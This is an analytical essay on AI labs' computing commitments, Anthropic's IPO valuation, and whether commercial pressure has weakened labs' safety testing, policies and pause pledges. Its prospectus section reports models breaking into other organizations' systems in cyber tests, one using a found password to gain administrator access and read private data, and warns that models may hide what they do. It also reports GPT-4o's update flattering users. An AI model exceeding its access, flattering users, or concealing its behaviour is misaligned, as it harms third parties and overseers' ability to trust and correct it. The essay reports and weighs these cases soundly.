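The labs have promised to spend much more in proportion to their income. Mowshowitz counted roughly $800 billion in commitments by Anthropic to buy computing power. *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026) quotes a venture capitalist's figure of $637 billion, while *Anthropic's S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom* (Garfinkle, 2026) puts the planned spending at up to $567 billion. Some of the difference may come from contracts that Anthropic can leave. For example, its deal with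 SpaceX could cost up to $120.5 billion through 2029, but either side can cancel it with 90 days' notice.

Even $567 billion in commitments is more than eight years of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace. But the company expects revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on revenue* (2026), which would make the commitments equal to about three years of revenue. Signing them made sense only if Anthropic expected to keep growing fast.

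OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November 2025 that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, so the cut is smaller than the totals suggest, from about $175 billion a year to perhaps $120 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). OpenAI will need either much higher revenue or a steady supply of new capital to pay for its plans.

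### From a forecast to a bond

A large data centre takes a year or more to build, so a lab has to decide how much computing power to order long before it knows how much it can sell. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that if a lab bought enough computing power for revenue of $1 trillion a year and took in only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. To make this decision, a lab needs a forecast of its own revenue over the next few years rather than an estimate of its theoretical market size.

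The lab then signs a contract with a cloud company. Fried points out that Anthropic's contracts run for years and require minimum payments even if it doesn't use the computers, whereas many of its customers pay by usage and can stop at any time. The lab therefore bears the risk that its forecast is too high until it runs out of money, after which its suppliers bear it.

A cloud company's order book is the total that customers have agreed to pay for services it hasn't delivered yet. In September 2025, Oracle announced that its order book had more than quadrupled in a year to $455 billion, and its shares rose 36% in a day. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over roughly five years. That averages about $60 billion a year, while OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13.1 billion.

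Finally, the cloud company borrows to build the computing capacity it has sold. Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds later that month. The buyers were relying on OpenAI's revenue forecast, whether or not they had seen it. Microsoft was exposed to the same forecast on a similar scale. It disclosed in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion order book.

This is the most direct evidence that projections affect spending. Oracle would not have built so much for a customer with $13 billion of revenue if everyone involved had expected that revenue to stay the same. But the forecasts in these contracts are private and cover only the next few years. The labs that made them had also usually underestimated their sales, so the forecasts can increase spending without being inflated.

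### What a year's chips have to earn

How much revenue does the spending require? The cost of a chip has to come back before the chip is obsolete, along with a return for whoever paid for it. For an outlay K, a yearly return r and a life of n years, the cash needed each year is

yearly cash = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n).

Suppose that $450 billion of the four companies' spending in 2026 goes on chips and related equipment that last five years, and that investors want 8% a year. The equipment then has to produce about $113 billion a year. If electricity, staff and other running costs take 40% of revenue, the revenue has to be

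$113 billion / 0.6 ≈ $188 billion a year

for five years. Buildings would add to this. The split between chips and everything else, the return and the running costs are all assumptions, but the life of the chips makes the largest difference. Cloud companies mostly spread the cost of servers over five or six years in their accounts. The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that two or three years was more realistic, and with a life of three years the same chips would need revenue of about $291 billion a year.

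OpenAI and Anthropic together sell about $118 billion a year at their latest rates. The four companies have other income from AI chips, which they also use for their own advertising, search and software and rent to thousands of other businesses. Still, $188 billion a year would pay for only one year's purchases. If the companies buy as much every year, they will eventually have five years' worth of chips in use and need about $940 billion a year.

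That sum is large, but it is only about 3% of a $30 trillion total addressable market (TAM). A company can therefore reject the TAM and still think the spending will pay off. That depends on whether AI revenue reaches hundreds of billions of dollars within a few years, which a TAM does not predict.

### The figures behind Anthropic's price

In August 2026, bankers and investors were pricing Anthropic's IPO as a multiple of the company's expected 2028 revenue, according to 李's report for a Chinese financial news site, *Anthropic IPO估值有多激进？*. They were discussing a valuation of about $2 trillion, or roughly ten times that revenue. At that multiple, raising the 2028 forecast by $10 billion would raise the valuation by about $100 billion.

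To choose a multiple, they looked at other fast-growing companies. SpaceX and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare were each worth about 41.6 times their expected 2026 revenue, and the software company Palantir about 53 times. If Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue only matches its third, its 2026 revenue will be about $50 billion, and 41.6 times that is $2.1 trillion. With this method, optimism about one company can raise the valuation of another. 李 reports that SpaceX's listing relied on forecasts that ran as far as 2029, so anyone who used its price to value another company was also relying on those forecasts.

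Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, similarly argued that investors would price Anthropic and OpenAI on fashionable measures such as annualized revenue, without working out what the businesses were worth. He tried to value Anthropic himself by estimating the size of the AI market and the company's share of it. The table shows his estimate, as reported in 金融界's *幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026), alongside two others. The New Street Research figures come from Seyfferth's *New Street empfiehlt Anthropic-Aktie mit Kursziel 105 Dollar* (2026). The New Street valuation is calculated from the firm's target share price.

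| Source of the estimate | Value of Anthropic | Revenue forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Bankers and investors, August | about $2 trillion | $190–200 billion in 2028 |
| Damodaran, October | $1.48 trillion | about $1 trillion in 2036 |
| New Street Research, November | about $1.9 trillion | more than $500 billion in 2030 |

All three start from a revenue forecast for a particular year, and none requires a market of $30 trillion. But a long-range market projection does affect Damodaran's valuation. Revenue of $1 trillion would be a quarter to a third of the $3 trillion to $4 trillion market he has proposed, so halving the market while keeping the same share would halve the revenue. His revenue range for 2036 is $200 billion to $1.5 trillion.

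Sceptics reached very different values. According to Dina (2026), in *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’*, the research firm New Constructs calculated that Anthropic would have to earn twice Nvidia's profits by 2035 to justify a $2 trillion valuation, and thought the company might be worth $144 billion. The finance professor Ludovic Phalippou valued it at less than $1 billion, without offering a cash-flow model. Phalippou (2026) argued in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* that the inputs to such models matter far more than the mathematics, and that nobody can forecast those inputs for such a young industry. If he is right, investors have little to check a projection against, so projections should influence them more easily.

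Anthropic's expected valuation fell before its shares went on sale. By late October it was $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026), and in a filing on 10 November Anthropic aimed for up to $1.4 trillion. Demand was stronger than expected, and *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the final price was above the planned range and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

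Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed that day at just over $97, while American stock indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Five days later they touched $75.61 and closed at $81.91, below the IPO price (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). On Friday 4 December they rose 11% to $91.88 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*), equivalent to a valuation of about $1.66 trillion.

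A total addressable market of more than $30 trillion is compatible with all of these prices, so it can't explain why they changed. Near-term revenue explains the autumn decline better. Anthropic's growth appeared to slow after July, and in October investors learned that OpenAI was selling about $20 billion a year less than earlier reports had said. But the whole market was also falling, and the record covers only three weeks of trading.

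Analysts still use the size of the market to promote Anthropic's shares. When the price fell below $83, analysts recommending the stock described the company as being at "the start of a very large adoption curve" (Chittum 2026, *Wall Street calls Anthropic ‘a steal’ and ‘generational opportunity’*). The technology analyst Ben Bajarin pointed out that businesses outside China spend almost $1.5 trillion a year on software. His figure is also a kind of total addressable market (TAM), but it is based on what customers already pay and is a twentieth the size of Anthropic's.

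SpaceX is a second case. Its prospectus included the $28.5 trillion TAM, and its shares rose quickly after listing in June at $135, but on 15 July they closed below that price for the first time. The Straits Times' *SpaceX shares slide below IPO price* (2026) attributes the fall to profit-taking and worries about the valuation, a $25 billion bond sale and higher interest rates. The TAM figure may have helped to sell the shares initially, but it did not prevent the fall.

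### From a higher price to more spending

A high share price lets a company raise more money for the same stake. Anthropic raised $119.5 billion through its IPO and a private sale of shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), in exchange for about 8% of the company. At August's valuation of $2 trillion, the same stake would have raised about $159 billion. The $40 billion difference is roughly how much more cash a more optimistic forecast would have brought Anthropic.

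However, Anthropic had signed the computing contracts described in its prospectus before investors saw the document, and it had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments. The share sale will help pay for spending the company had already decided on, although its leaders may have signed the contracts because they expected to be able to sell shares at a high price.

SpaceX raised money through a listing and bond sale, and in the first full quarter afterward its capital spending exceeded its revenue of $14.6 billion by $5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Spending Tops Revenue by $5 Billion* (2026). No company can sustain that without savings or outside capital. But SpaceX was also building for a large customer, Anthropic, whose payments could reach $3.1 billion a month, up from the $1.25 billion in SpaceX's prospectus, so even this case doesn't isolate the effect of investors'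 enthusiasm.

### When AGI meant $100 billion of profit

A contract between Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI in terms of profits. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, but its rights to OpenAI's technology would not cover anything developed after AGI. In December 2024, The Information reported that the two companies had agreed in 2023 to consider AGI achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

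The profit threshold for AGI protected Microsoft against the risk that OpenAI would announce AGI early and cut off its largest backer. It had no date, so it was not a forecast. The companies set it far above any profit OpenAI had earned, which made it safer for Microsoft to keep investing. Under this definition, a system that sold extremely well might have counted as AGI even if it was less capable than one that nobody could sell at a profit, which would not have counted.

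OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the contract term in October 2025. Under the new agreement, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 even if the panel verified one. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In April 2026, the companies revised the deal again so that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft run until 2030, up to a cap, regardless of technological progress.

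OpenAI and Microsoft both had a great deal of money at stake in their agreement, which relied first on a profit threshold, then on a panel, and finally on a fixed date. A fixed date is much easier to put into a financial model. But OpenAI committed to hundreds of billions of dollars of computing before April 2026, while its payments to Microsoft still depended on when AGI arrived. Uncertainty about AGI's arrival therefore did not prevent those contracts.

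### Other reasons to build

Companies might be spending this much even if nobody published a projection. The simplest reason is that customers are buying. Nearly 2,000 of them pay Anthropic at least $1 million a year, according to Fried. The effects of demand and projections are hard to separate while both are rising, but OpenAI's revenue stopped growing in the autumn of 2026, and its valuation target for its next private share sale has since fallen to $1.25 trillion. Nothing had happened to make the long-term market for AI look smaller, so investors seem to have been reacting to sales.

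Observed demand can't fully explain AI spending, because a company that orders a data centre today is building it for the customers of 2028. Someone has to extrapolate from current demand, as the telecom companies did with internet traffic, and that extrapolation is also a projection, even if it never appears in a report.

Executives often cite a different reason for spending on AI, the fear of falling behind. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of under-investing was "dramatically greater" than the risk of over-investing. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow was the greater risk. A company that already earns large profits from search or advertising may have this fear even if AI never creates a new market. If a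 rival's AI could take away half of a $200 billion business, spending to prevent that can be worthwhile under almost any forecast of AI revenue.

If companies spend mainly because they fear falling behind their rivals, published projections matter less, and correcting them would do less to stop the race. But the executives' statements are weak evidence of this motive, since "we can't afford to fall behind" also helps them justify the spending to shareholders who object to the cost. If fear were the main motive, each company's spending should follow its rivals' spending more closely than its own sales. All four companies have raised their spending plans together, but either fear or a general increase in demand could explain that.

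Professional investors had doubts early on. In Bank of America's November 2025 survey, fund managers who thought companies were investing too much outnumbered those who thought they were investing too little by 20 percentage points. The first group hadn't been the larger one in about 20 years. The four companies then raised their spending by 80%. Fund managers can sell their shares, but they can't easily stop a company that pays for its investments out of its own profits, and Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta. Investors' influence should increase as the companies borrow more. Construction has already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more than their businesses bring in.

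Cheap finance is a poor explanation for the latest increase. Government bond yields have reached their highest levels in nearly two decades in several advanced economies, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), and the Bank thinks AI investment may be helping to push up interest rates. Finance is still plentiful, however. The Bank estimates that large technology companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as the year before and around 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). Lenders accept this much debt because they expect AI to earn a lot, so the supply of finance also depends partly on projections.

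Governments have helped, mainly by removing obstacles. A US tax law of July 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it, instead of over several years. At a tax rate of 21% and an interest rate of 8%, the earlier deduction for chips is worth about 2.6% of their price. That helps a company spending $200 billion, but it is too small to explain an 80% increase in spending. Faster permits and power connections may matter more, because a shortage of electricity can stop even a fully funded project.

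### Whether the spending is justified

The strongest argument for the spending is that AI companies have reached very high sales while taking only a tiny part of their customers' budgets. Half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, and in the third quarter those payments made up less than 0.1% of these customers' total expenses. If that share rose to 1%, Anthropic's revenue from them would increase more than tenfold. Anthropic also still held nearly as much cash as it had raised in total, which some investors took as a sign of discipline. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but most of that was an accounting charge for notes that convert into shares.

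Defenders can add that the labs' past revenue forecasts were mostly too low, so suppliers who believed them did well. Most of the largest builders also have profitable businesses of their own, so they can use spare chips for advertising or search if demand from the labs is lower than expected.

However, Anthropic's revenue is less certain than its bills. In the first nine months of 2026, about a quarter of it came from five customers, and another 5% to 7% came from customers who broke its rules. Some outside experts suspect that many of these were rivals who queried Anthropic's models on a huge scale to train their own. Nearly half of first-half revenue came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also invest in Anthropic, supply its computers and compete with it. The businesses that buy through these marketplaces are real customers spending their own money, but if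 one of the three cloud companies got into trouble, Anthropic could lose a sales channel, a supplier and a source of capital at the same time.

The Bank of England warned on 26 November that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It was concerned that trouble in one place would become more likely to spread, because the same companies lend to, invest in and buy from each other, and outsiders can't easily see who owes what. It did not predict a crash. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies, among which the Bank counts SpaceX, have a total exposure of just over $4 trillion. That figure covers everything they might have to pay, including existing debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, and is not an estimate of likely losses.

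The Bank also noted that investors' expectations of AI companies' earnings had swung repeatedly, and said that AI investment had supported global growth. Both conditions make a mistaken forecast more damaging. If growth depends on AI investment and that investment depends on expected revenue, a fall in expectations would reduce incomes in the wider economy, including those of the businesses that buy AI.

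The total spending could also be justified even if many of the companies doing it lose money. AI revenue of $940 billion a year would cover the cost of the chips in the earlier calculation, but only if it went to the companies that had bought them. New Street Research forecasts more than $500 billion of revenue for Anthropic in 2030, and OpenAI was forecasting more than $280 billion for itself in the same year. Google, Meta and SpaceX are also building for their own customers. Each plan is possible on its own, but they may not all succeed together, which is how Cornell and Damodaran explained overinvestment in big markets. Because their contracts are long, labs that lose out to competitors will still owe their suppliers for the computers.

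## Whether commercial pressure has changed labs' safety decisions

A lab that owes hundreds of billions of dollars for computers has a strong reason to release its models on time. The best evidence of whether this leads it to do less safety work is what labs have decided when a test, a safeguard or a delay conflicted with a planned release. Labs usually explain these decisions, and they cite rivals more often than money. The two motives are hard to separate because labs fear rivals partly for the customers they could take.

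### Safety rules that depend on rivals

A lab's safety framework is a published document that sets out the tests and safeguards a model needs before the lab trains it further or releases it. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* to say that the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to stay more protective than the other developer.

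The reasoning is strongest for misuse. If a criminal can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing the same help. The reasoning is much weaker for a model that escapes its developer's control, since each lab's model is then a separate source of danger. Two labs that both keep the promise to stay stricter than the rival can't lower each other's standards, but a third lab that doesn't follow this rule can lower the standard for both, much as the most reckless player does in Polborn's model.

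Anthropic had a similar clause before OpenAI did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, but required it to then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The February 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is vaguer. It says that Google's adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other organizations across the field adopt similar ones, but it doesn't list conditions like OpenAI's.

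All three stated reasons concern rivals. A need for revenue poorly explains Google's clause, because its parent company, Alphabet, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, mostly from advertising. OpenAI, which was losing billions of dollars a year, adopted much the same rule.

The revisions narrowed the labs' safety policies in some ways and expanded them in others. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in April 2025, but it added research categories for models that hide their abilities or undermine safeguards. Google's September 2025 edition added harmful manipulation as a risk and extended some reviews to models that Google uses only internally.

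### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic made a stronger commitment, which was to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. According to the essay *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, version 3.0 replaced this commitment in February 2026 with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that Anthropic publishes and grades itself on.

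Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the change to Time (Perrigo, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*). He said unilateral commitments no longer made sense while competitors were racing ahead, and that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training. He denied that the company was giving in to market incentives. Anthropic also said that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments hadn't passed the rules it had hoped its policy would encourage. According to Time, Anthropic kept a narrower commitment to delay development if it both considered itself the leader of the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

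Competition explains only part of this, because Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise. By 2026, models were more capable, the highest safeguards had turned out to be very hard for one company to achieve, and a pause had become far more expensive. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion in 2023. In the month it dropped the promise, it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. This timing fits a commercial motive, but Anthropic was raising money so often that almost any decision would have fallen close to a funding round.

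The newsletter Memorandum calls Anthropic's argument coherent but points out that every participant in an arms race has used it. The argument is also hard to test from outside, because a lab that believes its absence would make the race more dangerous will behave much like one that wants the revenue, as long as racing is profitable.

Critics take a harsher view. Huxiu's *Claude现在是赛博田柯宇* (2026) cites the deleted promise, the resignation of a safety leader and Anthropic's rapid growth as signs that commercial interests had prevailed over safety. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published for Anthropic's stock market listing, accuses the company of quietly weakening its safety pledges while using its reputation for safety to attract investors. The signatories include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and several founders of other AI companies, some of whom might gain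 if Anthropic lost customers. The word "quietly" is an unfair description of the February revision, since Kaplan discussed it with a national magazine.

*What could be more topical on the EAF* reports an older complaint from a critic, who claims that Anthropic's leaders privately gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models and not push the frontier. Starting with Claude 3 Opus in 2024, Anthropic released models that it described as advancing the frontier. If the claim is right, Anthropic gave up this restraint long before it had large revenue to protect. But an impression from private conversations is much harder to check than a published policy.

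### Shorter tests and late reports

Criddle (2025) reported in the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its newest models, down from several months. Testers had about six months for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Some testers had less than a week for o3, which was due out the same month as the article.

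OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster and that it had tested its models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks. Automation could also explain the shorter testing, because automated tests can run thousands of questions overnight, but it doesn't replace the weeks in which a person tries things that nobody thought to automate. METR, which evaluates AI models, tested o3 before its release and cautioned that it had done so in a relatively short time and with simple tools.

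The people who spoke to the Financial Times blamed competition. One tester also thought that OpenAI wanted to release models faster because demand for them had grown. Demand is a separate commercial reason from competition, but this is one anonymous person's interpretation.

The best-documented case of haste is OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual conference. Staff told The Washington Post that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests into one week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe (Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski, 2024, *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe*). OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful.

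In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI wrote a week later that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, but that it had released the update anyway because automated tests looked good and users in a trial liked it. It called this the wrong decision. The evidence suggests that the commercial pressure in this case came from customers, since OpenAI gave users' approval more weight than its testers' doubts. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, which shows that a lab can quickly correct a failure its customers notice.

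Labs have also released models before publishing the reports that describe their safety tests.

| Model | Release in 2025 | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February | 25 February |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March, as an experiment | about three weeks later |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | none |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | about six weeks later |

Google regarded the March version of Gemini as experimental, although the public could use it. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 needed no report because it wasn't a frontier model. When a report is late, people are already using the model before outsiders can check the tests, though the tests themselves may have been done on time. The 2025 delays also don't correspond closely to commercial need. xAI had little revenue and waited longest to publish, while Google could have afforded to delay its release until the report was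 ready.

### Grades from outside

If competition were steadily weakening safety work, independent grades should fall. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for slower AI development, publishes an *AI Safety Index*. In the December 2025 edition, eight reviewers graded companies on 35 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, plans for controlling very powerful AI, governance, and information sharing. SaferAI, a French non-profit, scores how well companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. The institute's scores below run from 0 to 4.3, and SaferAI's are percentages.

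| Lab | AI Safety Index, July 2025 | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | SaferAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | 35% |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C− (1.76) | C (2.08) | 20% |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | 18% |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | 22% |

Four of the five grades rose slightly while spending on AI grew rapidly. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs that depend most on selling their models, received the highest grades. Neither result fits the idea that commercial pressure lowers safety at every lab.

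But the grades depend heavily on what labs publish. A company can raise its score by releasing a document it already has, without doing any more testing. The December edition also used a slightly different set of indicators, so part of the improvement may come from the scoring. No company got better than a D for its plans to control very powerful AI. Failure in this area would harm the most people, and it is also where customers are least able to tell good work from bad.

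A single lab's grade can also fall when it changes its rules. When Anthropic replaced some specific commitments with broader ones in October 2024, SaferAI lowered the policy's score from 2.2 to 1.9. All the grades in the table predate the removal of the promise to pause.

### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic's prospectus is useful because a company can face lawsuits if it misleads the people who buy its shares. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Anthropic wrote that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models, and that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Anthropic thus admits that its business plan and safety can conflict, though this passage doesn't show that they ever have.

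Some of the problems described in the risk section have already occurred. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had broken into real systems belonging to other organizations during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed settings and read a person's private information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own.

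Some safety problems come from using AI to save labour. Anthropic's models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the research meant to detect misalignment. Anthropic also warned that its ability to measure alignment may decline as models get better at hiding what they do (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It added that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophe, which would make liability a weaker deterrent.

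According to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the core of Anthropic's plan is for AI to help build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. On that reading, Anthropic would find it hard to slow down alone because staying in business depends on the fastest and riskiest kind of research.

Anthropic's shareholders have less influence over safety decisions than shareholders in most companies. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and generally choose a majority of the board. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. An investor angry about a delay can sell shares but can't easily replace the people who ordered it. Investors would have the same difficulty replacing leaders who decided to hurry. Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees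 together could overrule the trust.

Anthropic's legal duty to balance profit with public benefit is similarly flexible. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the sale of Twitter as an example of what the duty could change. Twitter's board had to accept Elon Musk's very high price even if it disliked him, while the board of a public benefit corporation could have considered other interests. By the same logic, the duty lets Anthropic's board defend an expensive delay but doesn't oblige it to order one.

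Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes that investors test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Outsiders have little evidence with which to judge this. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, observes that the prospectus treats harms as possible costs to Anthropic, and that the company's public-benefit disclosures describe effort rather than results. Chakravorti wants a second document that accounts for the harms to everyone else. It could show how often Anthropic had chosen safety when doing so was expensive.

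### The six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. The weights are the numbers that store what it has learned, so anyone who steals them has the model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage, in which Amodei attributes the delay to a higher standard of safety and not to any incident.

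Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic might extend the delay if necessary. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company would also experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the abilities of later models. Lotz also lists paused model launches among the company's voluntary measures. Pausing a launch may cost more in the short run, since a finished model earns less while it is unreleased.

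The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, estimated that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, about 5% to 7% of the delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small mainly because Anthropic can keep developing better methods while it waits, and the next model will benefit from them. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

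The waiting period would have a larger effect. In Lifland's model, if Anthropic kept to a 14-day wait throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed requiring by law would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, but the comparison between the measures is more dependable than the dates.

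A delay that hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives can still be worthwhile. The stated purpose of this delay was to improve security and alignment, and six weeks of work on preventing the theft of model weights could reduce risk even if the next model arrives on almost the same day. Lifland's estimate doesn't measure how much safer that model will be.

Readers of StanislavKrym's post disagreed about whether the delay was real. One suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety work. An outsider could tell whether the delay set Anthropic back or suited its existing plans by comparing the new start date with the company's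 earlier schedule, but that schedule isn't public.

The announcement is evidence against the strongest claim about commercial pressure, that it prevents a newly listed company from slowing down. It also complicates the claim that competition keeps labs from slowing down alone. Because others wouldn't stop, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February, but in November it delayed training even though nobody had agreed to stop with it. However, it had already raised a great deal of money, and the delay was short enough to keep it competitive. Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

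Investors didn't visibly punish the decision to delay, and the shares were higher on 4 December than on 24 November. Too many other things moved the price in those days to attribute the rise to the delay, but a severe reaction would probably have shown.

### What staff have said

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, but Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it never provided this. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

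Leike's statement is unusually good evidence because he ran the work in question, criticized the company under his own name and described a scarce resource going to other work. He blamed the focus on products, which suggests that the pursuit of money mattered at least as much as competition with rivals. He joined Anthropic, a competitor, later that month, but he had already made his criticism, and Altman didn't dispute its substance.

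The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and asked for protection for staff who raise concerns. They did not cite any particular decision.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned in February 2026. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but didn't say which actions he meant. Later in the year, after Jacob Coxon resigned, Amodei told the interviewer Anderson Cooper that Coxon's concerns weren't mainly about Anthropic. Nate Soares, writing as So8res in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), says Coxon disavowed this almost at once. Soares runs a research institute that wants to stop the development of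 superhuman AI. It is risky to infer a motive from a short resignation letter, and the people it criticizes aren't the best placed to interpret it.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 is even more disputed. The company said Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had committed a "breach of trust", and that an investigation had found they broke its policies on sensitive information. The three rejected this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR, the outside evaluator, was his job, and that he had been told the problem was how he communicated with it. The researchers feared that the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

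Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator. The messages would help settle the matter. Without them, the case shows a conflict between controlling information and allowing outside testing, but there is no good reason to attribute that conflict to sales, rivals or an ordinary breach of the rules.

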